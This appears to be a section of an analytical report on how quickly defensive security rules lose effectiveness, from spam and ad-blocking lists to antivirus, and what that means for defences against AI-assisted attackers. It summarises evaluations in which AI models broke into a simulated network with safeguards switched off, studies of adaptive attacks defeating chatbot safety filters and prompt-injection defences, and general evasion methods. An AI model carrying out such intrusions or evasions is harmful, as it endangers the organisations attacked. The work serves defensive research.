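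### Spam and phishing written by language models

The best evidence that attackers use language models on a large scale comes from spam. Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda analysed unwanted and malicious email from February 2022 to April 2025. By the end of that period, according to Columbia University, language models had written at least 51% of the spam in the collection and at least 14% of the business email compromise attacks, in which criminals pose as a colleague or business partner.

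KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI* explains how the researchers checked their detector. They assumed that people wrote all email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they counted any of those messages that the detector attributed to AI as a false positive. The method is sensible but works less well if human-written spam has since come to look more like a model's writing.

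Greenberg's *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* describes a collection of spam that had already been detected, so the 51% figure does not show that AI-written spam gets past filters more often. If it did, many AI-written messages would be missing from the collection and their true share would be higher than 51%, whereas the true share would be lower if filters caught them more easily. A proper comparison would need a sample of all incoming mail, with a record of whether the filter caught each message.

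The attackers used language models to improve their wording and produce several versions of the same message. Different versions can defeat a rule that matches exact copies, but spammers could already do that by adding random text, as they did against AOL. Unlike random text, a model's versions read naturally, so the variation itself is less likely to reveal the spam.

Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, also mentions A/B testing, in which attackers send different versions and compare the results. This could help them adapt to a filter or find the wording that most recipients respond to, and the share of spam that models write does not show which purpose matters more. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor who worked on the study, told Shein that AI-written spam was not a cause for concern as long as it remained text-based.

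Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that state-backed groups use language models to write fluent phishing messages in the victim's language and to keep up a conversation before sending anything malicious. Filters and employees relying on the traditional warning sign of clumsy grammar will miss more of these messages. A blocklist entry for the phishing site still works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.

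In September 2025 Microsoft described a phishing campaign in which the attackers had probably used a language model to disguise the code in an attached file. Microsoft's filters still blocked the campaign because they could use other evidence, such as how the attackers sent the messages and which website the file led to. One blocked campaign is weak evidence of the general success rate, since Microsoft can report only the campaigns it notices.

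### Hacking skill and its cost

Evidence of what AI attackers can do has grown much faster than evidence of their effect on defensive rules. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that both OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The network, called Zero Energy, is the hardest the institute has built. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier test network, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

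According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

No security team was watching the network during the test, so nobody could block the intrusion and force the model to find another way in. The test therefore does not measure how quickly a defensive rule decays. It is more relevant to how much time and money an attacker needs to adapt. One of the services that sold Instagram likes took three weeks to react to a block, perhaps because someone first had to write the necessary code. If a model can sometimes do skilled work of this kind in about five hours for $50, a shortage of programmers is less likely to delay an attacker.

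Some evaluators have begun to test evasion more directly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking tasks at least once, with evasion as one of the three subjects covered. An attacker who is free to keep trying may need only one success, but occasional success is less useful if each failure alerts a defender. The tasks also do not show how the model would perform against a defence that changed in response.

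## Why some rules last days and others years

Some defensive rules failed within hours while others worked for years, even before attackers had language models. Ad-blocking lists are a useful comparison because they record the age of every rule. Websites earn nothing from blocked ads, so they have a reason to evade the rules. However, the lists don't detect spam or fraud, and their opponents are mostly legal businesses.

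### How long ad-blocking rules keep working

EasyList, the most popular of these lists, is a public file that a few volunteers maintain. Some of its rules block requests to web addresses that serve ads, and others hide the parts of a page that contain ads.

Drazner, Jonker and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the effectiveness of web adblockers*, saved a copy of each of the 5,000 most popular websites every day for 120 days in 2017. Whenever a rule had matched a website at least once, they treated the two as a pair, and they calculated what share of pairs still matched as the rules grew older. This share fell by about 0.13% a day, or roughly 10% in 75 days. If the decline were exponential, the rate would be

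λ = ln(1/0.9)/75 ≈ 0.0014 per day,

which gives a half-life of about 490 days. EasyList also has exception rules, which stop other rules from blocking harmless content. With these included, the loss was about 15% in 75 days, for a half-life of about 320 days.

Neither figure is a safe forecast, because the decline stopped 75 days after rules were added. EasyList added a large batch of rules on day 45 of the study, so Drazner and colleagues could follow that batch for only 75 days. Later data come from a smaller and different set of rules, which may be why the decline stopped.

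A rule can also stop matching because a website has redesigned its pages or changed its ad supplier. For comparison, Drazner and colleagues examined Nano Defender, a less popular list aimed at scripts that detect ad blockers, and found no decay. If ordinary website changes had caused EasyList's decline, Nano Defender's rules should have declined too, unless such changes affect them less, which the researchers concede is possible. They also had enough data on Nano Defender for only about 45 days. At EasyList's rate, it would have lost about 6% in that time, which would be easy to miss in noisy data.

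These figures count lost matches, not ads that reached the user. If an advertiser moves to an address that another rule already covers, the old rule stops matching but the ad stays blocked.

### Old rules and evasive advertisers

In *Who Filters the Filters*, Snyder, Vastel and Livshits (2018) traced EasyList over nine years and found that half of the rules its editors removed had been on the list for more than 3.8 years. But editors often keep rules that no longer do anything. When Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018, 90% of the rules for web requests matched nothing.

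The 3.8-year figure also depends on what counts as a removal. Snyder and colleagues compared the list from day to day and counted 52,146 removals. Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks*, compared individual versions over almost the same period and counted 448,479. Some of the extra removals were probably rules that editors added and then quickly corrected, and including them would shorten the typical lifetime.

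Some very old rules still matched often. One from September 2010, which blocks images and certain other content from folders named "ads", matched 748,330 times in the 74 days. Among rules that matched anything, those already on the list at the start averaged 6.14 matches a day, compared with 0.65 for newly added ones, probably because the editors had dealt with the most common ad addresses first.

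To look for evasion, Snyder and colleagues checked whether a file that a new rule had blocked later appeared at a different address. They found four main methods:

| Change | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Moving the file to another domain | 1,612 |
| Removing the banner's dimensions from the address | 176 |
| Moving the file to the website's own domain | 84 |
| Removing a word such as "ad" from the address | 73 |

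Etherscan, for example, renamed a folder from "ad" to "gen". But advertisers generally did not move their files more often after a rule had blocked them. This fits poorly with the claim in *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking research, that trackers continually evade such lists. Snyder and colleagues identified files by their hashes, so they would have missed any advertiser who changed both a file and its address. They may also have counted some moves unrelated to blocking, since 499 of the 1,612 domain changes were from one Google domain to another.

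### Ad-blocking rules after six months

AutoFR is a program that writes ad-blocking rules automatically. It tries rules on stored copies of a website, checks whether the ads disappear and whether other text or images disappear with them, and keeps the rules that work best. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2023) used it to write rules for popular websites in January 2022 and retested them on the same sites that July. Only 6% of the sites needed new rules.

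AutoFR had produced rules for only 933 of the 5,000 most popular sites, so the 6% is apparently about 56 sites. For 29% of those, AutoFR could find nothing better than its existing rules, so only about 4% of the 933 gained from an update. The total loss of blocking was somewhat larger, with the share of ads blocked falling from 86% to 78% on sites where the rules did little damage to the page.

Most of the failures seem to have resulted from ordinary business changes. Of the failing sites, 40% needed extra rules because they had added space for more ads, and 23% needed completely new rules, typically because they had changed the systems that supplied their ads. Websites had little reason to react to rules from AutoFR, a research program, although 59 of its 361 rules were identical to ones in EasyList. The study therefore mostly shows how slowly such rules decay when nobody is trying to evade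 them.

### The cases side by side

The next table compares these results with the main measurements for spam, malware, phishing, payments and Instagram. It also includes a claim from *Rules Project*, a discussion on the Apache SpamAssassin spam filter's wiki, about rules posted to a mailing list.

| What the rule looks at | Measured loss | Over what time | How measured | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
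| Exact bytes of a malware file | 99% of hashes not seen again | 58 seconds | First and last sightings | Attackers vary every copy in advance |
| Address of a phishing page | Half of the sites offline, mostly before any listing | 5.5 hours | Repeated visits to reported addresses | Most addresses were never on the blocklist |
| Pattern in spam, posted to a mailing list | About 80% of effectiveness | 16 hours | One participant's experience | The spam campaign may have ended anyway |
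| Number of automated actions on Instagram | Services evaded the limit | At once for follows, three weeks for likes | Experiment with a control group | Only one platform |
| Known files and code patterns in antivirus products | Half of recall | 5 to 29 days | Products frozen for ten days | Later malware may have been harder to detect |
| Features of Android apps | Half of recall | 8 months in one test, about 3 years in LAMDA | Frozen classifiers tested on later apps | New malware families |
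| Addresses and page elements of ads, EasyList | About 10% of matches | 75 days | Daily copies of 5,000 sites | Redesigns and new ad suppliers |
| Addresses of ads, AutoFR | 6% of sites needed new rules | 6 months | Old rules tried again | Sites had little reason to react |
| Format of one line in spam (Mason's rule) | Slow decline, with many matches left | 1 year after publication | Matches in dated mail | Mason chose it because it had lasted |
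| Content of spam, SpamAssassin 3.2.0 | About a third of spam missed | Nearly 3 years | Old release run on archived spam | The spam came from traps |
| Code calculated by a chip card | Criminals still cannot easily copy the chip | More than 20 years | Industry experience | Fraud moved online |

These figures can't be compared directly because some give the share of malicious items caught, while others give the number of matches or websites, or how long a file circulated. A rule with a 10% loss in one row may protect people less well than a rule with a 50% loss in another, depending on how well each rule worked at first and what other defenses people had.

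The length of the test also affects the result. The antivirus test covered ten days after the freeze and gave half-lives of days, while LAMDA covered more than ten years and gave a half-life of years. Part of this difference is real, but many declines slow over time, and a short test measures only the fast early part.

A rule can also decay quickly while the product that uses it improves. KAIST CSRC's *is antivirus software actually getting better* (2026) reports that the detection rates of several regularly updated products rose through 2025, and some were above 90% by the end of the year.

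Comparisons within a single study are often better evidence of why rules decay than comparisons between rows, because the rows differ in so many ways at once.

### The cost of changing what the rule detects

A rule that blocks malware by its file hash fails on the next copy, because malware writers can change the hash with almost no effort. Chip cards have resisted copying for decades because a criminal needs a key from inside the hardware to copy one.

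Advertisers also seem to prefer easy changes. In Snyder and colleagues' data, moves to another domain were 19 times as common as moves to the website's own domain. An outside ad company needs the site's cooperation to use the site's domain, but other domain names cost so little that a network can use thousands of them. Alrizah and colleagues found that EasyList's editors added 8,541 domains belonging to one ad network, PopAds, in just over two years.

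Many rules survive even though they would be easy to evade. Etherscan evaded a rule by renaming a folder. Any other website could do the same, yet the 2010 rule against folders named "ads" was still matching about 10,000 times a day eight years later.

### How soon the opponent notices

Services that sold Instagram followers responded immediately when Instagram blocked their actions, but did not respond when it quietly removed the follows a day later. Instagram used both measures against the same services in the same weeks, so the difference is strong evidence that a rule lasts longer when opponents are slow to notice it.

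EasyList is evidence against this explanation. Advertisers can read a new rule as soon as the editors publish it, or open their own pages with an ad blocker to see which ads it blocks. Even so, the rules lost only about a tenth of their matches in 75 days.

### Whether evasion pays

Websites may have ignored Nano Defender because few of their visitors used it, which would explain the difference between it and EasyList. More than 173 million devices used EasyList in early 2019. A small number of users could also explain why spammers left Mason's rule alone while evading AOL's filter.

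Some companies sell services that get ads past ad blockers. When a page detects that an ad is missing, their code requests another through a disguised address and inserts it. In 2018, the ad blocker Adblock Plus set up a separate list of rules against these services. Le, Markopoulou and Shafiq found in *CV-INSPECTOR* (2021) that its editors changed it every 2.3 hours on average, compared with every 20 hours for EasyList. They made 671 rule changes for one website, reuters.com, in 17 months. Editors also change rules to correct their own mistakes, so these intervals don't measure how long rules last, but they suggest that rules fail much faster against opponents who are paid to evade them.

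Only about 927 of the million most popular websites appeared on this list. The real number of evaders may be higher, since the editors concentrated on sites they already knew about. *CV-INSPECTOR* suggests that the price of the services may explain why so few sites used them. A website loses revenue only from its own visitors, and that loss can be less than the cost of evasion even if a list has millions of users.

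Some rules, however, last even when opponents would gain a lot by defeating them. For example, criminals would profit enormously from copying chip cards, but they still cannot easily do it.

### Shared tools

Mason's rule may have lasted because many spammers were stuck with old copies of the same software. But shared tools can also make a rule fail everywhere at once. Alrizah and colleagues found 311 websites that had changed the labels identifying ads in their page code, forcing EasyList's editors to replace a rule. About 88% of these sites were clients of one ad network, Yavli. Of another 644 sites that changed the paths of their ads' addresses, almost half were Yavli's clients. A single company could evade the rules for all its clients. Sharing a tool therefore seems to prolong a rule's life only if users can't easily get a new version.

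### How closely the rule fits past samples

When Le and colleagues checked AutoFR's rules on 100 websites every four days for two months, 18 sites needed new rules. This is not a typical rate, because a third of the sites came from the group that had already failed. The rule for the Charlotte Observer, a newspaper, is a good example of the fitting effect. It matched a script's full file name, a long string of apparently random letters and digits, and needed replacing every four to ten days. Publishing software often generates such names automatically, so the newspaper may not have been trying to evade anything.

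Le and colleagues think a rule may last longer if it matches only part of an address, as some EasyList rules do. But broad rules cause more false positives. Alrizah and colleagues studied EasyList rules that had wrongly blocked legitimate content and found that 68% matched only part of an address. Over half of EasyList's false positives went unreported for more than a month.

A rule that closely fits past samples can still last. SpamAssassin's rule for "My wife, Jody" matched one exact phrase from a chain letter, and it worked for years because people kept copying the letter word for word.

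The cases suggest that opponents defeat a rule quickly only if they can tell that it is blocking them, can change what it detects, and would gain enough by doing so. The folder rule probably survived because most websites had too little to gain, and the chip because criminals could not make the change. This explanation fits the cases, but it was formed after looking at them, so they cannot test it. It also leaves out rules that fail by accident, like the one for the Charlotte Observer.

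### Does it help to keep rules secret?

If rules last longer when opponents are slow to learn about them, secret rules should last longer than public ones. The most striking evidence for this comes from the SpamAssassin discussion, where Loren Wilton wrote that a rule usually lost about 80% of its effectiveness within 16 hours of someone posting its text to the users' mailing list, and was virtually useless within a week. If the loss was exponential, the half-life was about seven hours. Discussing how a rule worked had no noticeable effect as long as nobody posted the rule itself.

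Wilton also reported that the same rules did not seem to suffer from being readable in SpamAssassin's public download. Spammers may have read the mailing list but not bothered to search through hundreds of rules in a download. Or people may have posted rules against whatever spam was common that week, and these rules would have become less effective when the campaign ended. Wilton mentioned that some rules partly recovered a few months later, which could happen if the same spam returned. The developers could have tested these explanations by posting a random half of their new rules and comparing them with the rest, but Wilton described no such experiment and gave no data.

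Ad networks seem to react to new rules within days. Alrizah and colleagues examined traffic records for 6,903 domains that supplied ads and found that 52% lost their traffic within three days of being added to EasyList. They attribute this to users' copies of the list refreshing every four days. If that is right, the networks may have been watching their own traffic rather than the published list, in which case keeping the list secret would have helped the editors little. Some networks also generated domain names at random and may have planned to discard them after a few days anyway. In a separate test of 1,400 domains over a longer period, only 61% had a significant change in traffic after EasyList listed them.

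Good evidence shows that opponents can get around rules they have never seen. Spammers worked out AOL's secret filter by trial and error, while Mason's public rule lasted at least a year. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) describes AVHunter, a program that infers which parts of a file determine an antivirus product's verdict without access to the product's internals. Seven months later, samples disguised using this information still worked well against updated versions of the products, and their average evasion rate had fallen by only about 7%.

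In the same wiki discussion, Justin Mason accepted that publishing rules was a problem but thought that secrecy would usually gain only a few months at a few sites. Other people might discover the same weakness independently. SpamAssassin's developers had once matched five different features of one spam program without realising that the features were connected. Mason also argued that openness attracted new contributors, and that forcing spam-software makers to keep changing their products annoyed their customers. He did think that information that could help convict a major spammer was worth keeping secret. According to SpamAssassin's wiki, rules that look excellent on one person's mail often show weaknesses when others test them. Mason's project had to develop in the open, so he was defending a policy he could not easily change.

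Mason's preferred solution was to publish new rules faster. This works only if developers update the rules in less time than spammers need to adapt. If Wilton's figures are right, a weekly update would be too slow for a rule whose text had appeared on the mailing list, but would have been fast enough for Mason's own rule.

A chip card's secret is different because attackers cannot find the key by trial and error. The bank can publish the method as long as the key stays hidden.

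Instagram hid the result of its rule for a day from the services it was fighting. This seems to have worked better than hiding the text of a rule, since opponents who work by trial and error need to know which attempts failed. The disadvantage is that the services' customers kept their new followers until Instagram removed them. A bank that delayed its response to a stolen card would have to let the payment through.

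## What the decay rates imply for rules fixed before an AI attacker acts

An automated attack can do its damage before anyone at the target has read the first alert. A defender can authorise software in advance to disconnect a computer or lock an account as soon as a test detects signs of an attack. But the defender has to write that test before the attack, and the attacker can change its behaviour after the test is written.

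Security companies already recommend authorising automatic responses in advance. Splunk's *Why Assume AI Breach is the Next Evolution in Security* calls for "automation and pre-authorization", with people supervising responses and overriding them when necessary instead of approving each one. In *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, Sinkewicz (2026) reports AI security specialist Yagub Rahimov's concern that human-led responses may be too slow. Many organisations have held back because automatic responses can disrupt their own business. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, Paul Nguyen of the security company Permiso gives the example of an employee who takes down the chief executive's email and fears being fired.

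### Decay and the update interval

Suppose that a rule's recall falls at a constant proportional rate λ, and that the defender restores it to its starting value every T days. Average recall, as a share of the starting value, is then

(1 − e^(−λT))/(λT).

The frozen antivirus products of 2017 had half-lives of 5 to 29 days, so 10 days is a reasonable example. A half-life of one day represents an attacker who makes rules decay ten times as fast.

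| Time between updates | Average, 10-day half-life | Just before an update, 10-day half-life | Average, 1-day half-life | Just before an update, 1-day half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% | 93% | 72% | 50% |
| 7 days | 79% | 62% | 20% | 1% |
| 30 days | 42% | 13% | 5% | Almost 0% |

The formula depends only on λT, so average recall stays the same if updates speed up by the same factor as decay. For example, if rules decay ten times as fast and the defender updates every 17 hours instead of every week, average recall stays at 79%.

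That holds only if every part of the update gets faster. If each new rule uses information that is already L days old, average recall is also multiplied by e^(−λL). With a 10-day half-life, weekly updates and a one-day lag, average recall is 74%. With a one-day half-life, updates every 17 hours and the same one-day lag, it is 40%.

Some of these delays come from installing and testing updates rather than writing rules. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2025) points out that many updates require restarts and downtime, so organisations already struggle to install them quickly. He also warns that an unreliable fix can cause the damage it was meant to prevent, so testing less to save time is risky. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) predicts that well-resourced defenders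 will gain from AI while others fall further behind. A small company that updates once a month would be in the bottom row of the table, however quickly the best vendors write rules.

An attacker who adapts ten times as fast may not make a rule decay ten times as fast, because only part of the measured decay comes from evasion. If evasion caused half of the decay behind a 10-day half-life, and only that half became ten times as fast, the new half-life would be 1.8 days. Weekly updates would then preserve 35% of recall, compared with 20% if all of the decay became ten times as fast. However, AI may also speed up the ordinary development of malware, which makes rules decay too.

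### Where the cases depart from the model

The cases contradict each of the model's main assumptions:

| Assumption | Contrary evidence | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall falls at a constant proportional rate | Android classifiers declined more slowly after the first few years | Too low for long intervals |
| Each update fully restores recall | Drebin, an Android malware detector, scored 0.82 with monthly retraining and 0.91 on mixed dates | Too high |
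| Updates reach every user at once | Phishing warnings took about seven hours to approach full effect | Too high |
| The defender's actions do not affect the decay rate | Instagram's opponents reacted to blocked follows but not to delayed removals | Either way |
| Attacks arrive at an even rate | Phishing emails arrive in bursts | Either way |
| Every attack does the same harm | A tenth of phishing attacks accounted for 89% of targeted victims | Either way |

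The second assumption may become less realistic with each round. *NetGuise* (2026), a study of disguising internet traffic from censors, tested what happens when the censor repeatedly retrains its classifier on disguised traffic. Each retraining helped less than the last, because the remaining disguises looked more like ordinary traffic. To catch them, the censor would have to risk blocking more legitimate traffic. A defender in this position could lose even if it updated as fast as the attacker.

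### More attempts, and fewer opponents who stand still

Many analysts expect AI to favour attackers. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says AI has traditionally helped defenders respond in real time, but warns that the newest models may help attackers more. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), most steps of an attack used to need skilled people, and turning a newly found vulnerability into a working attack took about three weeks on average. If AI does this work, defenders can no longer count on having those three weeks.

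*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers can profit even if their AI agents are not expert hackers, because each failure costs little and a few successes can make up for many failures. It also predicts that attackers will target unusual systems that were previously not worth the manual effort.

Some rules may have lasted so long because their least active opponents adapted little, and there would be no such opponents if cheap AI agents made everyone adapt. In the earlier example, the rule's recall falls from 80% to only 45% in 30 days because half of the spam it caught at first comes from senders who never change. If every sender adapted with a half-life of 10 days, recall would fall to 10% over the same period.

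However, a thousand AI agents running on the same model might all make similar attempts. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that the attempts in today's mass attacks on a given target typically all fail or all succeed, because they are all the same. The agents would be much more dangerous if each tried something different, an ability Lohn expects AI to add.

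Private testing by attackers is a more serious problem for a fixed rule. An attacker can install an antivirus product on a disconnected computer and alter a program until the product misses it, as REPLICANT did with surrogate classifiers. The vendor learns nothing from the failed attempts. A rule could therefore be obsolete before the first real attack, and a half-life measured on earlier attacks would not predict this.

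Defenders can rehearse too, but they have to find the weaknesses the attacker will use. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn imagines a defender's AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses while an inferior attacker's AI finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million. This assumes that the two AIs search differently enough that the better one doesn't find everything the inferior one does. A campaign may also need several weaknesses, and a failed attempt can reveal them to the defender.

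### What an AI attacker still needs

An attacker can rehearse only against the parts of a defence that it can copy. It cannot copy rules kept on a vendor's servers, and an outsider may not know how the target has arranged its network. The attacker has to test these parts on the live system, which can alert the defender.

Attackers also need accounts, servers and a way to profit, and software that writes better code does not provide all of these. Inside a victim's network, they have less computing power than the defender. In Lohn's example, a defender can scan a gigabyte of software for weaknesses, but an intruder who tried to process that much or send it elsewhere would risk detection. Attackers don't have this disadvantage when they can work on their own machines, as when they search publicly available code.

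When an attack fails, many defenders can benefit because they routinely share new signatures, whereas attackers who share a method risk revealing it. A rule also does not have to last for years if a better one will soon replace it.

Rules can also last longer if they restrict what an attacker can do, without having to recognise the attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) tested both approaches against text written to plant instructions in a language model. A defence meant to neutralise the instructions stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks, but 87% once the attacker adapted. A separate structural limit prevented the text from authorising any action. None of the adaptive attacks got past this limit, although only 12 attempts tested it.

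Limits on speed and quantity have a similar advantage. Lohn's brief recommends slowing suspicious connections, as login systems do when they lock an account after several wrong passwords. Once the services that sold Instagram followers learned to stay just below the daily limit, the rule blocked almost nothing and would have looked useless if judged by recall, but it still restricted how much they could do.

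Some analysts doubt that AI attacks will differ much in kind. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the urgent problem is the acceleration of existing methods. If so, rules against those methods remain relevant, and the defender's main task is to update them faster. By contrast, *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an Anthropic model that finds an unknown weakness, links it with others and takes over a whole system. A rule against a familiar method might still stop one step in that attack, but nobody could have written a rule for the unknown weakness.

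Lohn concludes that no single answer exists to whether AI will favour attack or defence, because both sides have too many different goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats how to shift the balance towards safety as an open question.

### Layers and relative speed

Most organisations have several defences, so an attacker who evades one rule may still meet others. In Lohn's mathematical study, an intruder must get past n defences in turn. Let r be the rate at which the defender detects intruders and τ the time an intruder needs for each defence. The probability of getting past all of them undetected is

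P = e^(−rτn).

If attacker and defender both become ten times as fast, the defender's rate r rises tenfold and the attacker's time at each defence τ falls to a tenth, so the probability P that an intrusion succeeds does not change. With ten defences and rτ = 1, about one intrusion in 22,000 succeeds. If only the attacker becomes ten times as fast, rτ falls to 0.1 and more than one in three succeed.

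Speeding up both sides equally still helps the attacker somewhat, because faster intruders can make more attempts in the same time. But for rτ = 1, each extra defence offsets a 2.7-fold increase in attempts, so seven more would offset a thousandfold increase. Lohn (2019) found in an earlier version of this theory, *Defense in Depth*, that defenders do not necessarily need to act as quickly as attackers.

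These results apply to defences that fail independently. Real ones often have a common weakness, as when several antivirus products use the same engine.

Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a defence they have beaten once remains beaten. In his example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to beat, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. The chance that any attacker beats all 15 unnoticed is less than 5%.

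Attackers could reverse this result by practising in private. If they practised on copies of ten of the 15 defences and then beat those ten at the first real attempt, each attacker would make about 95 failed attempts in the target's network instead of 285. Its chance of remaining unnoticed would rise from about one in two million to one in 130, and more than 700 of the 100,000 attackers would succeed. The protection in Lohn's example therefore comes mainly from the defender seeing failed attempts.

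Lohn later sounded more pessimistic. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an opinion article in which he warned that layered defences were breaking down against adaptive attackers operating at scale.

### Learning from the first few attacks

The best evidence that defenders can speed up comes from filters that stop people misusing AI chatbots. But fixed filters have a poor record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) found that none of 12 published defences withstood strong attackers who adapted to them.

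*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a filter can learn to block six methods of tricking chatbots into giving harmful answers after seeing one successful attack of each kind. A language model generated up to 1,000 variations on each method, and the researchers retrained the filter on these. The attacks' success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same six methods and more than 15 for altered versions that the filter had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests hardly increased. But the researchers had chosen the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was reacting to the updated filter.

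*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. It generates about 4,000 training examples for each new threat, retrains the filter and tests the result. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process takes 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models could not generate good examples.

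If a rule had a half-life of one day, its recall would fall to 50–63% of its starting value during one of these automated updates and to 7–31% during a manual one. The real loss could be larger, because these times exclude the period before Sangfor notices a threat, and the system also needs at least 30 examples.

Sangfor has a person confirm each new threat because an attacker could otherwise corrupt the system's training with misleading examples. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), another system for protecting AI agents, signs of a new attack start an investigation but never change an active policy automatically. Such checks limit how short the update interval can be. A defender can still authorise the response in advance and let people approve changes to the test that triggers it.

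*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed defences with a system that writes a new rule after each harmful failure. An automated attacker revised its requests after seeing the responses. On one language model, the attacker succeeded 35.2% of the time against the best fixed defence and 7.8% against the learning system. On two other models the gap was much smaller (10.1% versus 8.5%, and 13.9% versus 10.5%). The learning system could write a rule against an attack only after that attack had succeeded.

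### Many small attacks or one severe attack

A mail provider can afford to learn this way because one missed spam does little harm. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, worked out when learning from past attacks is good enough. In their model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a network, and spending more on a route makes it more expensive to attack. They measure the attacker's return as

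return on attack = payoff / cost.

The learning defender starts with no knowledge or protection. After each attack, it moves money towards the route the attacker used. Over enough rounds, the attacker's return approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence, even if the designer of that defence knew every route in advance.

Barth and colleagues' result requires that the defender can move money freely and that no single attack is catastrophic. Spam and most card fraud roughly meet the second condition. An attack that shut down a power grid might not, and the learning defender would have spent nothing on stopping it the first time. Peng and colleagues likewise say their own method may be inadequate where a single harmful output could do great damage. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016), a theoretical study of how often to update security, also assumes that the defender can learn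 from frequent break-ins.

Average recall can also be misleading when an attacker needs only one success. A filter that catches 95% of spam lets through 500 messages in 10,000, most of which people delete. With 20 independent attempts at a severe attack, the chance that the same filter misses at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The attacker may also be able to choose when to attack. If recall has a 10-day half-life and the rules are updated monthly, recall averages 42% of its starting value, but it is down to 13% just before an update, when a patient attacker would act. Ordinary spammers gain less from this because they send messages all the time.

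It is also harder to tell whether a rule against a rare attack still works. When a spam rule decays, its developers can see the number of matches fall. A rule against an attack that has never happened matches nothing whether it works or not, and a routine software change could disable it without anyone noticing for years. Some attacks would leave little evidence even afterwards. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic discovered a Chinese hacking campaign against 30 organisations only because the hackers used Anthropic's own model. Hackers who ran a model privately would not have left that evidence.

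In other respects the comparison with spam is too pessimistic. A spammer needs to get only one message past a filter, while a severe attack on a company may take many steps, any of which could expose it. The company can also use much stricter rules than a mail filter can. A filter that wrongly blocked 1% of ten million legitimate messages would block 100,000 of them. But few employees ever need to delete all of a company's backups, so software can hold every such request until someone approves it. This rule does not have to distinguish honest requests from malicious ones. The attacker would have to deceive the approver or get around the control.

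Strong defences could also change which attacks people attempt. An article in Lawfare argues that AI will make the least difference when states attack large organisations, because those organisations have more data to train their defences. It makes an exception for some attackers who, as such attacks become harder, may risk everything on one dramatic strike. A defence could then have high recall against everyday attacks while the remaining ones became more dangerous.

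When real attacks are rare, simulated ones can give defenders some of the experience they lack. Lohn's brief recommends rehearsing AI-driven emergencies, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* argues that defenders need offensive agents of their own. But the rules may fit the simulations too closely, like the classifiers that resisted REPLICANT only until it could use changes they had not been trained against.
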